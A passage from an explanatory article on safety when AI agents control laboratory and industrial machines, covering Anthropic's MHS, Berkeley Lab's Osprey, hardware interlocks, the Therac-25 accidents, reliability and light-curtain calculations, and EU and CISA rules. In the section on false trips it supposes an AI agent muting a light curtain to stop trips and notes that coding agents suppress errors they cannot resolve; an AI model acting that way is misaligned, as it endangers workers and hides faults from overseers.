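Anthropic says that MHS cuts the time needed to connect equipment from weeks or months to minutes or hours. Carnegie Mellon University, another early user, reported running a series of dilution experiments about three times faster. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) notes that the reported time savings are figures from Anthropic and organisations in the preview.

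The article's larger objection is that the announcement covers physical safeguards but doesn't explain how the system identifies agents, restricts their permissions, isolates networks, protects drivers from tampering or records commands. These protections matter for honest mistakes as well as attacks. Without narrow permissions, an agent that confuses two heaters can change the wrong one, and a temperature limit won't catch the mistake if both heaters accept the same range. Without a log, nobody can tell afterwards which command spoiled a sample.

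Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still requires expert oversight. It is using the preview to develop more safety evaluations and plans to publish what it learns when it releases MHS as open source. For now, outsiders know more about the trapped-ion filter than about MHS, because Wang and colleagues published the filter's code, its known gaps and how it restricts the agent's connection and logs every decision. A laboratory considering MHS should ask for the same information and test out-of-range commands on an expendable device.

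### Osprey: reviewing the whole plan first

The Accelerator Assistant, a system of cooperating language-model agents at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, relies more on human review. It is used at the Advanced Light Source, a synchrotron, which is a particle accelerator that supplies X-rays and ultraviolet light to more than 40 experimental stations. According to Berkeley Lab, the synchrotron's control system has over 230,000 variables, so even finding the right one takes expertise. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (2025) presents the assistant as the first such system at a working synchrotron.

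The assistant runs on Osprey, a software framework. Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc (2025) explain that when an agent works step by step, an early error can spread before anyone notices. Osprey writes a complete plan before it calls any tool, and in planning mode, operators can approve, edit or reject each step. Every step that controls the accelerator needs human approval, but code that only reads data can run without it.

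In one demonstration, a physicist asked Osprey how the electron beam's size changes as the gaps in certain magnet assemblies open and close. Osprey planned to find the relevant variables, look up the range of gaps used over the previous three days, write a script that moved each assembly through that range and back, and plot the results. An expert would normally need a couple of hours to prepare this.

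A person reading the plan can see that an experiment is pointless, or that another team needs the beam that afternoon. The trapped-ion filter can't detect either problem. But the plan doesn't yet contain the numbers. If one of the magnet assemblies was open unusually wide for maintenance during those three days, the script may include that position in its range. The operator therefore has to review the script as well as the plan, and Osprey can pause again to show the code before it runs.

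The script in the demonstration sets about 60 gaps for each magnet assembly, and an operator who approves such scripts every day will probably stop checking each value. Hellert and colleagues don't report how often operators found an error in a plan or a script. A filter can compare every value with the permitted range each time, leaving the operator free to judge whether the range and the experiment make sense.

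## Interlocks that work whatever the code does

An interlock responds to the physical state of the machine, such as an open gate or excessive pressure. A good one doesn't depend on the generated program, so it works just as well when that program is wrong. A filter checks commands, so it can't detect a hand under the arm or a blocked pipe.

### What each interlock detects and switches off

| Interlock | What sets it off | What it does |
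|---|---|---|
| Guard switch | Someone opens a gate or cover | Stops the hazardous movement |
| Light curtain | A hand or body breaks one of a row of infrared beams | Stops the hazardous movement |
| Emergency-stop circuit | Someone presses a button | Disconnects the motors from their supply |
| Safe torque off | A signal from any of the devices above | Blocks the pulses that a motor drive needs to turn the motor |
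| Thermal cut-out | A heater reaches a fixed temperature | Opens the heater's circuit |
| Relief valve | Pressure overcomes a spring | Lets fluid escape |

Safe torque off removes the motor's force but doesn't brake. A spindle keeps turning for a while, and a raised arm sinks unless it has brakes that close when the power goes off. For such cases, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires a lock that keeps the guard shut until the danger has passed. It also treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, because they help only if someone notices the danger in time.

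Larger machines have a *safety controller*, a separate computer that reads the switches and decides which motors to stop. It typically has two processors that run the same checks and turn off the outputs if their results differ. Engineers lock its program after testing it, and an AI agent should not be able to change it.

### Separate sensors, and safety without power

An engineer can protect the overflowing tank by installing a second level switch above the first and wiring it in series with the coil that holds the inlet valve open. If the level reaches the second switch, the switch cuts the current and a spring closes the valve, even while `InletValve` is still `TRUE`. A broken wire also closes the valve, so the circuit is fail-safe, like the normally closed stop button.

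Suppose the program would overfill the tank once in 100 fills, and the second switch fails once in 1,000 times it is needed. If the two faults are unrelated, the tank overflows once in 100,000 fills. If the program and the interlock instead share one level switch that sticks once in 1,000 fills, the tank overflows each time it sticks, which is 100 times as often.

The parts that cut the power can fail too. A contactor's contacts can weld together, so many machines have two contactors in series and check that both have opened before they allow a restart.

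### Therac-25: the same error with and without interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. It massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*. The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current that electron treatment did, because a metal filter in the beam's path absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the filter into place for X-rays and beam-spreading magnets into place for electrons. Full current with the turntable in the wrong position could kill a patient.

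The Therac-20 radiation therapy machine had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. In the later Therac-25, AECL replaced many of them with software checks.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed `x` for X-rays, corrected it to `e` for electrons and started the treatment. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the one she had requested. She pressed the key to proceed, and the same thing happened. The reading was low because the concentrated beam had overwhelmed the dose sensors. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested he had received 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second. He died five months later. The centre had treated more than 500 patients with the machine before the accident.

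The Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25, but its hardware interlocks prevented injuries. They also hid the error, which nobody recognised until after the Therac-25 accidents. A laboratory should therefore investigate every interlock trip as a possible sign of a software fault, especially before reusing the code on a machine with different interlocks.

*Safety analysis of the Therac-25* reports that an inspection of two critical functions found no improper paths through the code, but that the code was too complex and the time too short for the inspection to give much confidence. The remedy was to add interlocks that did not depend on the computer. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) describe one, a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and shuts off the beam after a single pulse.

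Leveson and Turner warn that in complex software "there will always be another bug". They add that missing or mistaken requirements cause most computer-related accidents, and coding errors cause far fewer. An independent interlock protects against both. In *The Therac-25*, written thirty years after that machine's accidents, Leveson found that designers of safety-critical systems still often replaced hardware interlocks with software or put software in control of them.

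### Reliability levels, and 340 years of testing

ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 grade a safety function by how often it fails dangerously, meaning that it would not act when needed. ISO 13849 uses performance levels a to e, and IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SILs) 1 to 4. The ISO ranges below come from Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*, and the corresponding SILs apply to functions in frequent or continuous use.

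| ISO 13849 level | IEC 61508 level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | None | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |
| b | SIL 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| c | SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 hours |
| d | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| e | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |

SIL 4 covers rates from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ and has no equivalent in ISO 13849. The ranges come from the 2006 edition of ISO 13849-1. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, says the revised standard changes the measure's name from a "probability" to an "average frequency", with no technical change.

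Someone might hope to show by testing that a generated program is good enough for level d. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the calculation is short:

```
P(no failure in t hours) = e^(-λt)

For 95% confidence:    e^(-λt) ≤ 0.05
so                     t ≥ ln(20) / λ = 3.0 / λ
With λ = 0.000001:     t ≥ 3.0 million hours, or about 340 years
```

If the program failed once in a million hours on average, only 5% of tests this long would pass without a failure. A single failure during the test raises the required length to about 4.7 million hours. For level e, the failure-free test would take at least 3,400 years.

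Running 1,000 simulations in parallel would shorten the 340 years to about four months, but the result would apply only if the simulated plant produced rare events, such as a sticking valve, as often as the real one does. Any change to the program would also mean starting the count again from zero.

AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the Therac-25 software for 2,700 hours, then clarified that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Even 2,700 hours without a failure would show only that dangerous failures happened less than about once every 900 hours. In its safety analysis, AECL put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and gave no justification for that figure.

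According to Keyence's *PL Parameters*, engineers calculate an interlock's performance level from its circuit structure, the expected life of its parts, the share of faults it detects, and its protection against common-cause failures. These figures describe hardware, which wears out at random times. A programming error causes a failure every time certain inputs arrive, and running the same program in two channels puts the same error in both. The standards therefore also set rules for how people specify, write and check safety software. A generated program that has not gone through that process should get no credit in the safety calculation, however well it has performed in tests.

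### When a faster program makes the light curtain too close

A light curtain protects people only if the machine stops before they reach it. The standard ISO 13855 covers how far away the curtain must be. In its basic form, the formula is:

```
S = K × T + C
```

S is the minimum distance from the curtain to the hazard, and K is a person's approach speed, 1,600 mm per second for walking. T is the time from when someone breaks a beam until the machine is at rest. C allows for how far a hand can reach through before the curtain detects it. For a curtain that detects objects 30 mm wide, C is 8 × (30 − 14), or 128 mm.

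Suppose the curtain and its controller take 0.05 seconds to respond, and an arm moving at half a metre per second takes another 0.25 seconds to stop. S is 1,600 × 0.30 + 128, or 608 mm, and the installer puts the curtain at 700 mm. A language model then writes a new program that moves the arm twice as fast. With the same braking force, the arm takes twice as long to stop. The arm also carries a heavier load, which raises its inertia by 60% and lengthens the stop further.

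| Program | Time for the arm to stop | Total time T | Distance needed | Is 700 mm enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 s | 0.30 s | 608 mm | Yes |
| Twice the speed | 0.50 s | 0.55 s | 1,008 mm | No |
| Heavier load | 0.40 s | 0.45 s | 848 mm | No |
| Both | 0.80 s | 0.85 s | 1,488 mm | No |

With the faster program, a person can reach the arm about 0.36 seconds after breaking the beam, almost 0.2 seconds before the arm stops. This can happen even if the curtain is working perfectly and the program has passed every simulation and dry run. Whoever approves a new program should therefore compare its top speed and heaviest load with the values in the original distance calculation. If either is higher, someone has to measure the stopping time again.

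A software limit on speed also helps here. But if people's safety depends on that limit, it is part of the safety function and needs the same reliability level as the curtain. Many safety controllers and motor drives can monitor speed at such a level.

*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a more flexible safety design for AI-run laboratories. Software would continually calculate whether the machine can stay within its safe region, and replace an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. For example, it could slow an arm as someone approaches. But the software can guarantee that the arm stays within its safe region only if the sensors are accurate and the mathematical model of the arm is correct, so it would also need a reliability level before anyone moved the curtain closer.

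### Signals that let a program switch off a guard

Some interlocks have to let material through. A safety controller can *mute* a light curtain, which means ignoring it briefly, while a pallet passes. If the controller takes the muting signal from the ordinary PLC, a generated program can switch off the curtain by mistake:

```
IF PalletAtGate THEN
    MuteCurtain := TRUE;
END_IF;
```

As in the overflowing tank's program, no line sets the variable back to `FALSE`, so the curtain stops protecting anyone after the first pallet. Production runs normally and no alarm sounds. Wiring the muting sensors directly to the safety controller is safer. The controller can require two sensors to detect the pallet in the right order, and it can end the muting after a fixed time. The reset button should also be wired directly to that controller, so no program can restart the machine after a trip.

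Before approving a program, a reviewer should list every signal that passes from the ordinary controller to the safety controller and work out, for each one, what happens if it stays on forever.

A program can also weaken an interlock by relying on it. If the tank's inlet valve closes only when the upper level switch cuts the current, the tank never overflows in testing and the program appears correct. But that switch is the only protection, and at 20 fills a day, an interlock that fails once in 1,000 demands will let the tank overflow about once every 50 days.

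### Frequent false trips

The operator in Tyler pressed the key to proceed because the Therac-25 often stopped for no serious reason. According to Leveson, another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Operators could resume up to five times with a single key before the machine required a full reset. The Tyler operator's training had also led her to believe that the machine's many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible. This evidence comes from one machine and concerns people who overrode warnings, but a guard that stops production for no reason similarly tempts people to override it.

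Generated code can cause such stops. If a new path swings the arm's cable through the light curtain, the machine stops on every cycle. A worker under pressure may defeat an interlock, for example by fixing a spare magnet to a magnetic guard switch. An AI agent asked to "stop the line tripping" could similarly set `MuteCurtain` to `TRUE`, just as coding agents suppress error messages they can't resolve. Logging each trip with the command running at the time makes it easier to find the path that needs changing.

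### Using a model to write the safety rule

A language model can also help to write the rules that an interlock enforces. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, had a model read ISO 13849 and extract the quantities for a stopping rule. Engineers then verify the rule. Two small computers apply it, using cameras to find people near a robot. The language model takes no part while the robot is running. The rule is:

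```
distance ≥ (maximum relative speed × signal delay) + 1.5 × braking distance
```

The longest signal delay in each of three test scenes was between 53 and 58 milliseconds. The paper presents the system as a path towards level d and does not claim certification.

The case for this method is that standards are long and people interpret them inconsistently, while the resulting rule is short enough for an engineer to check by hand. That check is essential, because this rule appears to leave something out. It counts the distance the robot travels while braking but not the distance a person walks in that time. Suppose a robot moving at 1 metre per second brakes to a stop in 0.4 seconds as someone walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second:

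| | Rule | Actual closing distance |
|---|---|---|
| During a signal delay of 0.058 s | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.30 m (1.5 × 0.20) | 0.20 m |
| Person's walk while the robot brakes | Not included | 0.64 m |
| Total | 0.45 m | 0.99 m |

Even with the seemingly cautious margin of 1.5, the total is less than half of what this case requires. ISO 13855 avoids the problem by including the machine's stopping time in T. The paper doesn't show whether the language model or the researchers left out the stopping time. Either way, an engineer should work through a new safety rule with real numbers and compare it with an established formula.

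Huang and colleagues focus on timing and do not report how often the cameras missed a person. Their system also waits two seconds before reporting a faulty sensor, to avoid false triggers. A person can walk 3.2 metres in that time, so protection during the delay depends on the second computer. Engineers can reasonably use a model to draft rules and look for missing hazards, while deriving the final distances independently.

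### What current rules and guidance require

ISO published the first part of its revised robot standard, ISO 10218 (*Robotics — Safety requirements*), in February 2025. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, the revision spells out requirements for safety functions that earlier editions only implied. Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards* reports that it also adds cybersecurity requirements and classes of robot with their own safety requirements and test methods. The standard does not cover surgical or consumer robots, but its principles can be useful for robots outside its scope, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*.

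The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*. Several of its requirements bear directly on generated code:

- Errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. The rule makes no exception for code that a model wrote.
- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change them in a way that could be hazardous.
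- Guards must not be easy to bypass, and the failure of a part in an interlocked guard must stop the machine or prevent it from starting.
- A change made by software can count as a "substantial modification" if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk and so requires new protective measures. Doubling the arm's speed in the light-curtain example might qualify.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an independent assessment of safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour. A program that a model writes once and that then stays fixed doesn't appear to fall into that category. The European Union exempts machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, but a standard robot arm bought for a laboratory doesn't obviously qualify.

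An amendment published on 24 July 2026 moves the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the European Commission still has to set out the details in a separate legal act.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in power stations, waterworks and other critical infrastructure, because they can fabricate plausible but false information. The agencies recommend keeping a person involved in critical decisions and having a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. Where AI changes control logic, they suggest safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and points at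 which a person can intervene. They also warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further errors.

CISA and its partners mainly address AI systems connected to a plant, not programs that a model wrote beforehand. Their concern about fabricated information applies to both, as does their advice to test first on test equipment, then on realistic hardware, and only then on the production system.

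### Harm within the permitted range

An interlock responds only to the few physical quantities its sensors measure. A liquid handler can dispense 500 microlitres instead of 50, or reuse a pipette tip between DNA samples, without opening a guard or exceeding a speed limit. A plate reader that measures the wrong wells produces false data without any dangerous movement, and nobody may notice until another laboratory fails to reproduce the result.

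A heater can ruin a sample in the same way. If its thermal cut-out opens at 110 °C, a program that crashes and leaves the plate at 80 °C overnight will never trip it. Lowering the cut-out to 75 °C would prevent this but would also stop every intended job at 80 °C. The harm comes from how long the sample stays hot, so a timer protects better. This can be the watchdog described earlier or a timer that switches the heater off after the longest permitted run.

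The Therac-25 shows that an interlock can protect against a wrong dose if the dose can be measured physically and some level is always unsafe. The circuit added after the accidents could stop the beam when a pulse was too intense for any patient, but it could not distinguish a prescription of 180 rads from one of 200. Likewise, a fixed stop on a syringe pump can prevent it from delivering more than any patient could tolerate, but the right amount for a particular patient has to come from the prescription.
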